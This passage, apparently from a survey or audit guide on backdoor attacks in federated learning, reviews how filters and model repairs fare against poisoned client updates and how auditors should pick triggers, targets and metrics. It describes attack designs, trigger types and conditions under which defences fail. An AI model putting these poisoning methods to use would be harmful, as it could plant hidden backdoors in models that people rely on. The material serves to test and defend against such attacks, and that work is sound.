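| FoolsGold | 1.85 | 76.03 |
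| MESAS | 1.85 | 2.37 |

With similar data, Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME nearly doubled the attack success rate (ASR). Krum keeps a single update, and it evidently kept a malicious one. Multi-Krum and FLAME produced an ASR close to that of malicious clients alone, so they must have discarded mostly honest updates. Krauß and Dmitrienko explain that this trigger did not show up in the Euclidean distances that Krum uses. The test doesn't contradict Krum's proof, which covers at most eight malicious clients out of 20, but a real server can't tell when it has more than that.

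FoolsGold and MESAS exactly matched the honest-only model's clean accuracy and ASR in the first column, which suggests that they removed all nine malicious clients and no others. In the second column, MESAS scored well below the honest-only model, so it can't have kept exactly the honest clients and probably rejected some of them. These results come from MESAS's own designers.

### When clients' data differ

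*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine filters, including FLAME, FoolsGold and FLTrust, on five image datasets and one dataset of loan applications. By default, 25 of 100 clients took part in each round, and 30 per cent of clients were malicious. Each malicious client poisoned a fifth of its data and trained on one part of a split trigger. A defence counted as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by at most 3 per cent.

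Some experiments gave each client only two or three classes. Others divided each class among clients by a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the shares are. A value of 0.5 makes them moderately uneven, and 0.1 makes them severely uneven. The experiments also added different amounts of noise to clients' images, or gave some clients much more data than others.

Uneven labels weakened these defences the most. FLAME succeeded in most settings, but at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 the ASR was 91.87 per cent. In the same setting, the ASR was 93.45 per cent with FreqFed, which compares updates after converting them into frequencies. FLTrust generally left the ASR above 92 per cent and caught only about half the malicious updates. FoolsGold coped with noisy images and unequal amounts of data, but the ASR exceeded 92 per cent when labels were uneven. FoolsGold compares clients'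 last layers, which depend on the labels in each client's data as well as on any backdoor, so malicious clients with different labels no longer looked alike.

Noise in the images had little effect on any of the filters. Nearly every defence failed on CINIC-10, which is harder than CIFAR-10 and has 4.5 times as many images in the same number of classes. Defences also failed more often with larger networks.

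When each client held data from two classes, FoolsGold failed if 20 per cent of a malicious client's data was poisoned but succeeded at 40 and 50 per cent, because heavier poisoning made the client's updates easier to recognise. An audit that tested FoolsGold only against heavily poisoned clients would therefore overestimate how well it works.

Ye and colleagues also tested a semantic backdoor in an extreme case where each honest client held only one class. Only FoolsGold stopped it. The malicious clients held the same kind of images and sent similar updates, while the honest clients differed from one another even more than before. FoolsGold had failed against the split trigger, although labels were uneven in that case too.

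They conclude that filters of this kind cannot reliably resist backdoors, and recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield only where clients' data differ mildly. The negative results are convincing for the split trigger they used, whose size, position and target stayed fixed. The successes are weaker evidence, because they counted an ASR of 19 per cent as a success, and that rate would usually fail Claim 1.

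Uneven data only partly explains why these defences fail. Lavond and colleagues gave clients balanced data, and the median, trimmed mean and FLTrust still failed to prevent the backdoors they tested, even when only 10 per cent of the updates were malicious. This was a hard test for the defences, because the same malicious clients took part in every round from the first.

### Counting what got through

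Suppose the weight in the example has already reached 0.65 when the server switches on a perfect filter. The filter blocks every further malicious update but does not lower the weight. Only honest training can do that, and training on the honest clients' data may not push the weight down. The robust learning rate can push a weight backwards, but it responds to disagreement among updates in the current round and keeps no record of earlier ones.

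Ye and colleagues saw this with FLDetector, a filter that predicts each client's next update from its previous ones. It needs several rounds of history before it can reject anyone. The ASR rose rapidly in those rounds, then declined only gradually once the filter was active. They judged FLDetector by the share of malicious updates it caught, because the ASR still reflected malicious updates accepted earlier.

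An audit should report a similar figure beside every ASR:

$$\text{admitted share} = \frac{\text{malicious updates that entered the aggregate}}{\text{malicious updates sent}}$$

In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, defences generally succeeded when they admitted less than 5 per cent of malicious updates. However, this share alone does not determine the ASR. FLTrust admitted roughly half the malicious updates in their tests, and the ASR stayed above 92 per cent. When Lian and colleagues tested FLTrust, it admitted 58 per cent, but the ASR ended at 6.6 per cent, probably because only four of their 100 clients were attackers, compared with 30 in the tests by Ye and colleagues. The auditor should therefore report both the number and share of malicious updates admitted, and the share of honest updates rejected.

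Some rules limit a client's influence without accepting or rejecting the client outright. For FoolsGold and FLTrust, which give each client a weight, the auditor can add up the weights given to malicious clients. Clipping admits every client, so the auditor should measure how much of each malicious update's size remains afterwards. The median and trimmed mean treat each model parameter separately, and the simplest check for them is to aggregate the same round with and without the malicious clients and measure the difference between the results.

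These figures help interpret a low ASR. If the admitted share is zero from the first round onward, the model never received the backdoor, and a dormant copy is unlikely. If half the malicious updates were admitted, the model may still contain a backdoor that is building up or that honest training has suppressed but not removed. Calculating these figures requires knowing which clients are malicious, so it can be done in simulation but rarely for a deployed model.

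### When the server sees only the sum

Most of these rules need individual client updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) lists Krum among the methods that a server cannot apply under secure aggregation. The same holds for any filter that measures distances between updates, compares them with a reference or sorts their values. Krum also creates a privacy risk because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues note, it exposes the one model it selects, from which someone could partly reconstruct that client's training data.

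Adding noise still works, because the server can add it to the sum. Clipping is harder, because a malicious client could skip it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* suggests range proofs, which are cryptographic evidence that a hidden number lies within a limit, but making them efficient enough was still an open research problem in 2019.

RFA was designed to work with secure aggregation. Each repetition of its calculation is a weighted average, which secure aggregation can compute without revealing any client's contribution. Pillutla and colleagues say that RFA requires three times as much communication as FedAvg. The method covers poisoned data and altered updates, but it requires clients to follow the aggregation protocol. Pillutla and colleagues state that no scheme built from such averages can be robust against clients who don't. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) instead builds resistance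 to malicious clients into the secure protocol.

Another approach is to reveal only the sums of client updates over small groups. In FedGT, the server places clients in overlapping groups, sees one total per group, tests each total and works out which clients best explain the failed tests. Quality Inference (QI) originally used the random groups of clients selected for each round. It raises the scores of the clients in a round when the model improves more than in the previous round, and lowers them when the model gets worse.

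Xhemrishi and colleagues adapted both methods to a setting where all 15 clients take part in every round, and combined evidence over 20 rounds. They measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 when a method flags every malicious client and no honest one. With five malicious clients and similar data across clients on CIFAR-10, FedGT scored 0.58 from a single round and 0.96 from all 20. When the clients' data differed (non-IID), FedGT's multi-round score was 0.50, while QI scored 0.84.

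Repeated grouping can weaken privacy. Late in training, a client's model barely changes between rounds, so the server may be able to combine totals from different groups and isolate one client. QI also has difficulty detecting backdoors that leave clean accuracy intact, because it scores clients by whether the model improves on a test set. An auditor should therefore check what kind of misbehaviour produced a reported detection score before treating it as evidence about hidden triggers.

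## How defences that repair the trained model work

If a server starts filtering late or misses some poisoned updates, its model may contain a backdoor. A repair tries to remove the backdoor by changing the model itself. The server usually doesn't know the trigger, so it can't simply train the model to ignore it. Some repairs first try to reconstruct the trigger, which a later section covers. The others assume something about where the backdoor is in the model or how it differs from normal behaviour, and a backdoor that doesn't fit the assumption can survive.

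### Pruning and fine-tuning

A network passes information through small units called neurons, which in most image models output zero unless their input is positive. Backdoors often use neurons that stay almost inactive on clean images, because the normal task leaves them free. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) used this to repair centrally trained models.

The server runs clean images through the model and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, where the network has combined simple visual features into complex ones. It then removes these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Finally, it fine-tunes the remaining network by training it briefly on clean data with a low learning rate. The server needs labelled clean data to check accuracy and to fine-tune.

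Liu and colleagues tested three backdoors. In a face recogniser, sunglasses made the model identify the wearer as one particular person. In a model that recognised spoken digits, a noise pattern raised each answer by one. In a traffic-sign detector, a sticky note made the model misread the sign, and any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Trigger | No repair | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
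|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise pattern | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Sticky note | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

Fine-tuning alone barely affected the sticky-note backdoor. Training changes a weight according to how much it contributes to errors. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean image contributes nothing, so its weights don't change. Pruning removes those neurons, and fine-tuning can then change the ones that remain.

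The 29 per cent is hard to interpret without a clean reference model. The measure for this backdoor was the share of accuracy lost when the sticky note was present, and a note might make a sign harder to classify even for an unpoisoned model.

Pruning also has no reliable stopping point. The attack success rate dropped sharply only after 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons had been pruned. A real server can't measure that rate, so it might stop pruning too soon.

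A backdoor can also share neurons with the normal task. In a digit recogniser that Liu and colleagues backdoored this way, pruning had to reduce clean accuracy by 55 per cent to bring the ASR down to 13 per cent. The loss of accuracy was only 4 per cent when the backdoor used separate neurons. Fine-tuning works better on shared neurons because clean data activates them, and fine-pruning brought the digit recogniser's ASR to zero. On the traffic signs, however, the ASR was still 37 per cent after fine-pruning. Liu and colleagues don't guarantee removal, since the repair starts from weights that the attacker influenced, and nearby weights might perform just as well on clean data while keeping the backdoor.

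### Making fine-tuning stronger

Super-fine-tuning, an existing method, raises the learning rate in its first phase to push the weights further from their backdoored values than ordinary fine-tuning does. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025, revised May 2026), Fenaux, Wang and colleagues found that it often destroyed federated models because the weight changes grew out of control. Their version, clipped super-fine-tuning, caps the size of the gradient, which determines each change.

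The server had 2,000 clean images, which is 4 per cent of CIFAR-10's training set and slightly fewer than the average client held. It trained for 100 passes and kept the version with the highest clean accuracy, so it didn't need the attack success rate to decide when to stop. More clean data made little difference.

The repair removed an ordinary pixel-patch backdoor planted by one of 20 clients. Against a stronger attack, also by a single client, the attack success rate after the repair was 87.47 per cent.

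### Distillation and federated unlearning

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher can be the backdoored model. It behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so a student that starts from new random weights and trains on those inputs should learn only the normal task. The server needs inputs for the teacher to classify, but not their labels.

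If the inputs contain the trigger, the student can learn the backdoor from the teacher's outputs. This risk is greater with semantic triggers, such as racing stripes, because they occur in ordinary photographs.

Federated unlearning instead tries to reverse what a malicious client did. The server keeps a running total of each client's updates. Once it has identified an attacker *a*, it subtracts that client's share from the final weights $w_T$. Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, write the ideal result for *m* clients who all take part in *T* rounds as

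$$w' = w_T - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_{t,a} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

The last term corrects for the attacker's influence on the honest clients' updates. Those clients trained from weights that the attacker had already changed, so they would have sent different updates without the attack. The server can't calculate this term without repeating the training, so it leaves it out.

For example, suppose one of ten clients keeps pushing the single weight from the first section towards 1, while each honest client's training moves it 5 per cent of the way back to 0. After ten rounds the weight is 0.55, but the attacker's contributions add up to 0.69, because some of them only replaced what honest training had removed. Subtracting those contributions takes the weight to −0.14, when it would have been 0 without the attack. After 50 rounds, the same subtraction would give −1.34.

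In a real model, errors like this affect many weights and can ruin its accuracy. Wu and colleagues therefore follow subtraction with distillation, using the original backdoored model as the teacher and the model damaged by subtraction as the student. They tested this with ten clients, one of them malicious. All ten held similar data and took part in every round. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent.

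| Treatment | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 / 96.2 | 99.7 / 96.0 | 92.4 / 100 |
| Further training by honest clients | 84.2 / 94.3 | 99.7 / 86.5 | 92.2 / 100 |
| Distillation into a new model | 78.6 / 1.7 | 98.3 / 7.5 | 88.1 / 12.3 |
| Subtraction only | 32.9 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 5.6 |
| Subtraction, then distillation | 84.8 / 2.2 | 99.2 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 7.5 |
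| Retraining without the attacker | 84.3 / 3.8 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 8.9 |

The model in the last row serves as an approximate clean reference. Subtraction followed by distillation produced an ASR equal to or lower than that model's on all three tasks, which is good evidence for Claim 1. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the repaired models relearn the backdoor quickly, so their results don't settle Claim 3.

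The case for subtracting the attacker's updates is that it guarantees removal of the backdoor, since only those updates carry it. The correction term in the method's formula undermines this argument, because honest updates also depend on the attacker's. An attack success rate of zero also proves little on the traffic-sign images, where the model classified only 11.2 per cent of clean images correctly after subtraction.

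They also conclude that distillation doesn't pass on the backdoor. The traffic-sign results give some reason for doubt, because the attack success rate was 7.5 per cent for a new student model and zero for the retrained model. The student was 98.3 per cent accurate, so low accuracy can't easily explain the difference. Some of the backdoor may have reached the student through clean images.

In a separate test on handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues added triggered images to the data used for the distillation that follows subtraction. The attack success rate stayed low as long as these images made up less than 10 per cent of the data. Naturally occurring triggers are usually much rarer than that, so contamination by chance may not be a serious problem.

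In practice, the server must also know which clients were malicious. It must have seen their individual updates too, which secure aggregation prevents. Missing one attacker can leave a backdoor behind. When four clients had each planted a piece of one trigger, unlearning only one of them left the whole trigger working. *FedTrident* (2026), which applies subtraction to models that classify road conditions, also treats the result as an approximation. It does not subtract updates that a filter had already rejected, since these never entered the model.

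Attackers can also abuse unlearning. *BadFU* (2025) describes a dormant backdoor that is activated by a legitimate-looking unlearning request. *Get Rid Of Your Trail* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2023) shows how attackers could use unlearning to erase their own backdoor and avoid detection.

### Correction guided by an outside model

If the backdoored model is an unreliable teacher, the server can use one that took no part in the training. CLIP-Fed, the defence proposed in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with written descriptions. It combines a filter with a repair after each round.

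The server first uses a generative model to produce images from descriptions such as "a small airplane beneath a cloudy sky", so no client has to share data. It then adds noise to the image frequencies that a visible patch of pixels disturbs most. The noise is meant to imitate a trigger, and the images keep their correct labels so that the trained model learns to ignore such disturbances.

In each round, the server groups the clients' models by similarity, averages the largest group and repairs the result in two steps. The first corrects how the model represents images internally. For an image of class *c*, the model produces a list of numbers *v*, and CLIP produces a similar list $e_k$ from the name of each class *k*. One part of the training loss is

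$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v, e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq c}\exp(\cos(v, e_k)/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Reducing this loss moves the image's representation towards the right class name and away from the others. A second part does the same with CLIP's representation of the image. This should counteract a backdoor that has pulled triggered images towards the target class. In the second step, the model learns to match CLIP's predictions as well as the correct labels.

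Gai and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID data. On CIFAR-10, CLIP-Fed reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a fixed patch from 96.11 to 2.77 per cent and that of a split trigger from 91.69 to 1.86 per cent. Clean accuracy rose in both cases, probably because the model also learned from CLIP. Both repair steps contributed. In another set of runs, the ASR of the fixed patch was 2.62 per cent with both steps, 6.30 per cent without the first and 7.37 per cent without the second.

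The other two attacks are a weaker test because they reached only 14.18 and 18.05 per cent on CIFAR-10 with no defence. All four attacks sent every class to a single target, so the results provide little evidence about narrow targets, such as only striped cars. The added noise imitates a patch of pixels, so it may not help against a trigger that is a natural object. This repair could also miss a neuron that none of the server's images activate, as fine-tuning can.

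Besides the ASR and accuracy, Gai and colleagues present two-dimensional maps of the model's internal representations. Without the defence, most triggered images form a separate cluster. After 200 rounds with the defence, the triggered images lie among clean images of their true class. This is some evidence that the model changed internally, but such maps discard most of the information in the representations and don't show whether the backdoor would return quickly under further training.

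### What repair costs in clean accuracy

Pruning damages accuracy when the same neurons serve both the backdoor and the normal task. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) call this neuron entanglement. They tested repairs on federated models with non-IID data, where 20 to 40 per cent of clients were malicious and the triggers were one or several pixel patches. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced average accuracy from 81.67 to 72.65 per cent and left an attack success rate of 8.67 per cent. On traffic signs, it reduced accuracy from 96.18 to 42.43 per cent and left an attack success rate of 9.78 per cent.

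These losses are far larger than those Liu and colleagues found with fine-pruning, which were at most 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues also found a large loss on CIFAR-10, where fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 13.2 points and the ASR by only 45.1. An auditor therefore can't assume that the original results for a centrally trained model apply to a federated one.

Wehbi and colleagues propose a repair that keeps all the neurons. During training, each client selects unusual examples from its own data and trains a small generator to produce similar images. The server averages the generators and uses the result to make 1,000 images that should resemble triggered ones. It then trains the finished model to give every class equal probability on these images, while still classifying 500 clean images correctly. The ASR fell to 4.04 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 3.88 per cent on traffic signs, with accuracies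 of 77.88 and 91.23 per cent. The method assumes that malicious clients train their generators as instructed.

The training goal creates a second problem for an auditor, because a model that is uncertain about triggered images may rarely output the attacker's target but still misclassify the images. The robustness rate would show this, but Wehbi and colleagues report only the ASR and clean accuracy. They also took the 500 clean images from the test set, which could slightly inflate the measured accuracy if they also evaluated the model on those images.

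### Why filters and repairs might need each other

A server could avoid some of the cost by leaving the repair less to remove. Fenaux and colleagues develop this idea into a theory about the size of the change that a backdoor requires. They define the deviation δ as the distance between the expected average update of honest clients, *H*, and that of malicious clients, *M*:

$$\delta = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H}\Delta_k\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k \in M}\Delta_k\right] \right\rVert_2$$

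The expectations average over chance differences in data and training.

Filters and robust aggregation, the anvil, should work best when δ is large, because a malicious update then stands out or exceeds a limit. Repairs, the hammer, should work best when δ is small, because a little clean training can then undo the change without damaging the model. From this, Fenaux and colleagues infer that each filter removes the backdoor when δ is above a threshold $\delta_1$, and each repair removes it when δ is below a threshold $\delta_2$.

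Suppose the filter stops every backdoor with a deviation above 5, and the repair removes every one below 2. A backdoor with a deviation of 3 would survive both. A repair that handled deviations up to 6 would close this gap. The paper conjectures that there is at least one filter and one repair for which the repair's threshold $\delta_2$ is at least as high as the filter's threshold $\delta_1$.

The paper calls its two main steps propositions but supports them with informal arguments, not proofs. Filters plausibly catch large deviations more easily. That every filter has a threshold is a much stronger claim, and clipping is a counterexample because it admits every update, however large the deviation. In the paper's tests, one malicious client out of 20 achieved an attack success rate of 90.49 per cent against clipping.

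A single distance also leaves out the spread of honest updates and the direction of malicious ones, so a filter may treat two updates with the same δ differently.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning failed to remove some backdoors because they used neurons that clean data didn't activate. Even a small change confined to such neurons could survive fine-tuning, although the theory predicts that small changes are the easiest to remove.

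### What the combined defences achieved

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks against 13 existing or new defences and tested them on seven. They assumed an attacker who knows every honest update in the round as well as the defence's rule and settings. Real attackers would rarely know this much, so these are worst-case tests. Each of the seven defences failed with between one and four malicious clients out of 20, and with eight, the attack success rate exceeded 98 per cent against all of them. Fenaux and colleagues describe all 13 defences as broken, but they infer this for the other six from their similarity to defences they had tested.

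They then combined clipped super-fine-tuning with six filters or robust rules, including two not yet described. Multi-Metrics scores each client's model by its distances and angles to the others and keeps the 30 per cent with the lowest scores. Median of means averages random groups of clients and takes the median of the group averages. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each combination, or for eight if none did.

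| Combined with clipped super-fine-tuning | Malicious clients | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 8 | 13.66 | 74.86 |
| Krum | 8 | 26.87 | 76.03 |
| Multi-Metrics | 8 | 35.51 | 79.56 |
| Norm clipping | 4 | 67.86 | 83.50 |
| Median of means | 2 | 84.73 | 79.11 |
| Median of means, averaged over ten repetitions | 2 | 94.26 | 81.18 |

Fenaux and colleagues call the first three combinations undefeated, meaning that the ASR stayed below 50 per cent. It also did so when clients had non-IID data and on a set of handwritten digits. This is an improvement on Krum alone, which failed against one malicious client, but it is not full removal. Against ordinary attacks, the three combinations had an ASR of 3 to 4 per cent in 11 of 12 tests, so the background rate is probably no higher than that. If so, all three would fail Claim 1 under any strict margin, because their ASRs were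 13.66 per cent or more.

The improvement also came with lower accuracy. With eight malicious clients and no defence, the model was 84.64 per cent accurate, 5 to 10 percentage points more than the three successful combinations. Adding the repair to FLAME reduced accuracy from 80.06 to 74.86 per cent, but adding it to Multi-Metrics increased accuracy slightly.

These results support the conjecture only if the attacks were close to the strongest possible. Fenaux and colleagues argue in a third proposition that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter combined with any repair, and they reuse the attacks they designed for the filters. The argument holds only if the size of the deviation decides whether a backdoor survives repair. If the deviation's location in the network also matters, a different attack might succeed.

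They measured only the ASR and clean accuracy, so their experiments don't test Claim 3.

### When training continues after the repair

The deviation δ describes a single round, but a repair has to undo what has built up over all rounds. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) call the build-up of poisoned updates that get past a defence backdoor leakage. They trained models on handwritten characters for 12,000 rounds with 3 per cent of clients malicious. The ASR eventually approached 100 per cent under every existing defence they compared, including Multi-Krum, RFA, FLAME and FoolsGold.

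A single repair would not stop this if the same clients kept taking part. The server would have to repair the model repeatedly, as CLIP-Fed does, and each repair could reduce the model's accuracy.

Wang and colleagues leave the main model unrepaired and undefended, and train a second model from scratch on updates that pass a filter, stopping before it learns the backdoor. The server uses the second model's answer only when the main model predicts a class that might be the attacker's target. When the data for that class changes, the server trains a new second model. The defence reduced the ASR by 95 to 99 per cent on handwritten characters with almost no loss of accuracy. But the main model still contains the backdoor, so an auditor would have to test the two models together as well as separately.

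## Choosing which triggers and targets to test

An auditor who tests only one trigger may wrongly conclude that a defence works. Dao and colleagues tested Krum, which keeps only the update with the closest neighbours, on a model that recognises handwritten characters. The attack success rate was 0.2 per cent when the trigger was a pixel patch and 96.5 per cent when the triggers were rare inputs, with the same dataset and share of malicious clients.

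Before training any models, auditors need to list the trigger and target combinations they will test. For each combination, they should record how to make the test inputs and which of them to count, because a mistake in either can make a working backdoor look absent.

### Which inputs to count

A target includes a rule for which inputs the attacker wants misclassified. Let *S* be the set of source classes, the classes that the rule covers, and let *t(y)* be the label that the attacker wants for an input whose true label is *y*. Then

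$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\,[\,f(x \oplus g) = t(y) \mid y \in S\,]$$

where *t(y)* differs from *y* for every class in *S*. The definition in the first section covers the commonest case, in which *S* contains every class except the target and *t(y)* is always the same label.

| Target | Inputs to count | Mistake that hides a working backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Every class to one | Triggered inputs from all classes except the target | Checking the wrong target class |
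| One class to one | Triggered inputs from the source class only | Averaging over all classes |
| Several classes to one | Triggered inputs from the source classes, with a separate rate for each | Pooling the classes, when the backdoor still works on one of them |
| Every class shifted to another | All triggered inputs, each compared with its own shifted label | Comparing them all with a single label |
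| Several trigger-target pairs | For each pair, only the inputs with that trigger | Testing one pair, or averaging over all of them |

Averaging the ASR over classes can hide a backdoor. A common dataset of German traffic signs has 43 classes. Suppose a backdoor turns every triggered stop sign into a priority sign and affects no other class. The ASR on stop signs is 100 per cent, but the average over the 42 non-target classes, if they are equally common, is 1/42, or 2.4 per cent, which could be mistaken for the background rate. Similarly, if a backdoor raises every digit by one, an auditor who checks only how often other triggered digits become a 4 will measure an ASR of 1/9, or 11 per cent, even if the backdoor always works.

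The auditor can avoid both errors by adding the trigger to inputs from every class, storing every prediction, and tabulating true labels against predicted ones for the defended model and the clean reference model. If the count in a cell is much higher for the defended model, this suggests that a backdoor survived, whatever rule the attacker used. This method requires more queries but no further training.

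### How to build the triggered inputs

The table covers seven kinds of trigger. For each, the auditor counts only inputs from the source classes, and the third column lists any further condition.

| Trigger | Test inputs | Inputs to count | Mistake that hides a working backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch: the same few pixels on every image | Paste the patch onto unused images, at the attacker's size and position | Images that still show the whole patch after preprocessing | Letting a crop remove part of the patch |
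| Split patch: each malicious client trains on one piece | Paste all the pieces in their original layout | The same as for a fixed patch | Changing the gaps between pieces |
| Whole-image pattern: a faint pattern over the entire image | Add the pattern at the attacker's strength and save without compression | All source-class images | Compressing or resizing the image, which can erase the pattern |
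| Optimised pattern: malicious clients tune it to the model during training | Use the latest version from the same training run | All source-class images, also on the clean reference model | Reusing a pattern from another run or an early round |
| Natural feature: an object or attribute that a camera could record | Photograph the feature or edit it into images, and keep a copy of each without it | Images that clearly show the feature | Trying only one colour or style of the object |
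| Rare inputs: unusual members of a class act as the trigger | Collect new examples of the same unusual kind and add nothing | Only the unusual examples | Mixing them with ordinary members of the class |
| Text phrase: particular words in the input | Insert the phrase into unused texts where the attacker placed it | Texts that still contain the phrase after any shortening | Cutting the phrase off or rewording it |

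Software errors can also distort the result. Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after preprocessing steps such as normalisation, which rescales the pixel values. In a deployed system the trigger is already in the original image, so the test should add it before preprocessing. One program allowed pixel values that no real image could produce, and the attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected this. Another study had used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it.

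There may be few examples of rare inputs to test, so the results can be uncertain. If none of 20 examples produces the target output, the true rate at which such inputs produce it could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

An optimised pattern can work even on a model that nobody has poisoned. Dao and colleagues measured ASRs of up to 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client trained on the backdoor. The pattern evidently exploited features that the model already associated with the target class. An auditor who expected the ASR to fall to zero would blame the defence for a weakness that was there from the start, so the auditor also has to test the same pattern on the clean reference model.

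### How much the trigger changes the result

Dao and colleagues ran the same defences against five kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, they began with a model that honest clients had trained for 2,000 rounds, then ran the 300-round attack described in the first section. The fixed and split patches had the same number of pixels. Two attacks used optimised triggers. A3FL tunes a patch, and IBA trains a small network to generate the pattern. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

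| Defence | Fixed patch | Split patch | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100.0 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
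| Clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6 | 2.1 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 100.0 |

A defence's result in one column does not predict its results in the others. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a harmless task in the model and uses it to detect poisoned updates, had the lowest ASR of any defence against A3FL but did badly against the ordinary patch. FoolsGold did far better on rare inputs than on the patch, and Krum did the reverse. Dao and colleagues write that Multi-Krum kept ASR on rare inputs below 20 per cent, but their results show 35.4 per cent. They also gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates to expect in each round, which a real server would not know.

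The robust learning rate looks best on rare inputs, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.8 per cent. But its ASR reached 100 per cent at some point during training for all five triggers, so the average depends as much on when the ASR was measured as on how well the defence worked.

On handwritten characters, the gap between patches and rare inputs was even wider. Without a defence, the ASR was 65.2 per cent for the fixed patch and 91.6 per cent for rare inputs. Krum cut the fixed-patch ASR to almost zero but did not reduce the ASR for rare inputs. The related Multi-Krum filter caught 26.3 per cent of malicious updates for the fixed patch but only 2.1 per cent for rare inputs, so the rare-input updates must have looked like honest ones. This is plausible because each client in the dataset holds one person's handwriting, so honest updates already vary a great deal.

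The robust learning rate had an ASR of zero for rare inputs on this dataset. This is weak evidence that it removes backdoors, because in a separate test without attackers it produced a model with 27.9 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 74.8 per cent for FedAvg.

The split patch shows why each row of the matrix needs an undefended poisoned model. On handwritten characters, its ASR was 0.2 per cent with no defence and between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent with each defence, so the defences had nothing to remove. Dao and colleagues argue that split patches work poorly when the server selects malicious clients at random, because the pieces then arrive in different rounds. When they made the attackers take part together, as the original study of split patches did, the attack became stronger. A tester who includes this trigger may have to schedule the malicious clients together and report having done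 so.

The schedule also matters for an ordinary patch. In a second experiment on CIFAR-10, all the malicious clients took part in a single round and enlarged their updates. Compared with the results in the table, the ASR fell from 82.6 to 0.8 per cent under the trimmed mean and rose from 5.1 to 75.8 per cent under Krum.

*BackDFL*, the August 2026 benchmark, tested A3FL and IBA in learning without a central server, where each participant combines its model with those of its neighbours and applies the defence itself. By default, there were 20 participants, each connected to ten others. *BackDFL* reports the highest ASR found in any honest participant's model, a stricter measure than the average.

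*BackDFL* tested 13 defences on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic-sign dataset, with participants holding either similar or differing data. IBA reached an ASR of at least 50 per cent in 75 per cent of these tests, A3FL in 35 per cent and Neurotoxin in 21 per cent. Neurotoxin changes how malicious participants train rather than what the trigger looks like, so the comparison mixes the effect of the trigger with that of the training method. *BackDFL* reports only that static triggers were generally less effective, without giving the results, so it can't show how a defence's results on simple patches relate to its results on optimised ones.

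Against IBA on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was at least 67.7 per cent for every defence. On traffic signs with similar data, six defences held it to 10 per cent or less. *BackDFL* attributes the difference to CIFAR-10's classes being harder to separate. Dao and colleagues saw high rates before any poisoning, so part of the CIFAR-10 figure may also be unrelated to the attack.

When clients' data differed, only three of the 13 defences kept IBA's attack success rate (ASR) on traffic signs below 50 per cent. Under Multi-Krum, the ASR rose from 4.6 per cent with similar data to 84.1 per cent with differing data. An audit that used similar data for every client would have given Multi-Krum nearly the best result.

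*BackDFL* also includes a comparison with a central server, using phone-sensor data on people's movements. Three defences had attack success rates (ASRs) of roughly 16 to 21 per cent, which the paper describes as complete removal. That description would be justified only if an unpoisoned model had about the same ASR.

### Natural features and their colour

Most tests of federated defences use artificial patches as triggers. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used objects that could appear in an ordinary photograph. In one task, a model classified hair as black, blond, brown or grey, and the attacker wanted it to answer "black" for anyone in sunglasses. In the other, a small blue hat above a stop sign was meant to make the model classify it as a different sign. Two of the eight clients were malicious, all eight took part in every round, and their data differed.

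They compared ordinary training on poisoned data with an attack designed to account for robust aggregation. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. The FilterFL defence tries to isolate what each update adds to the model and exclude the part that carries a backdoor.

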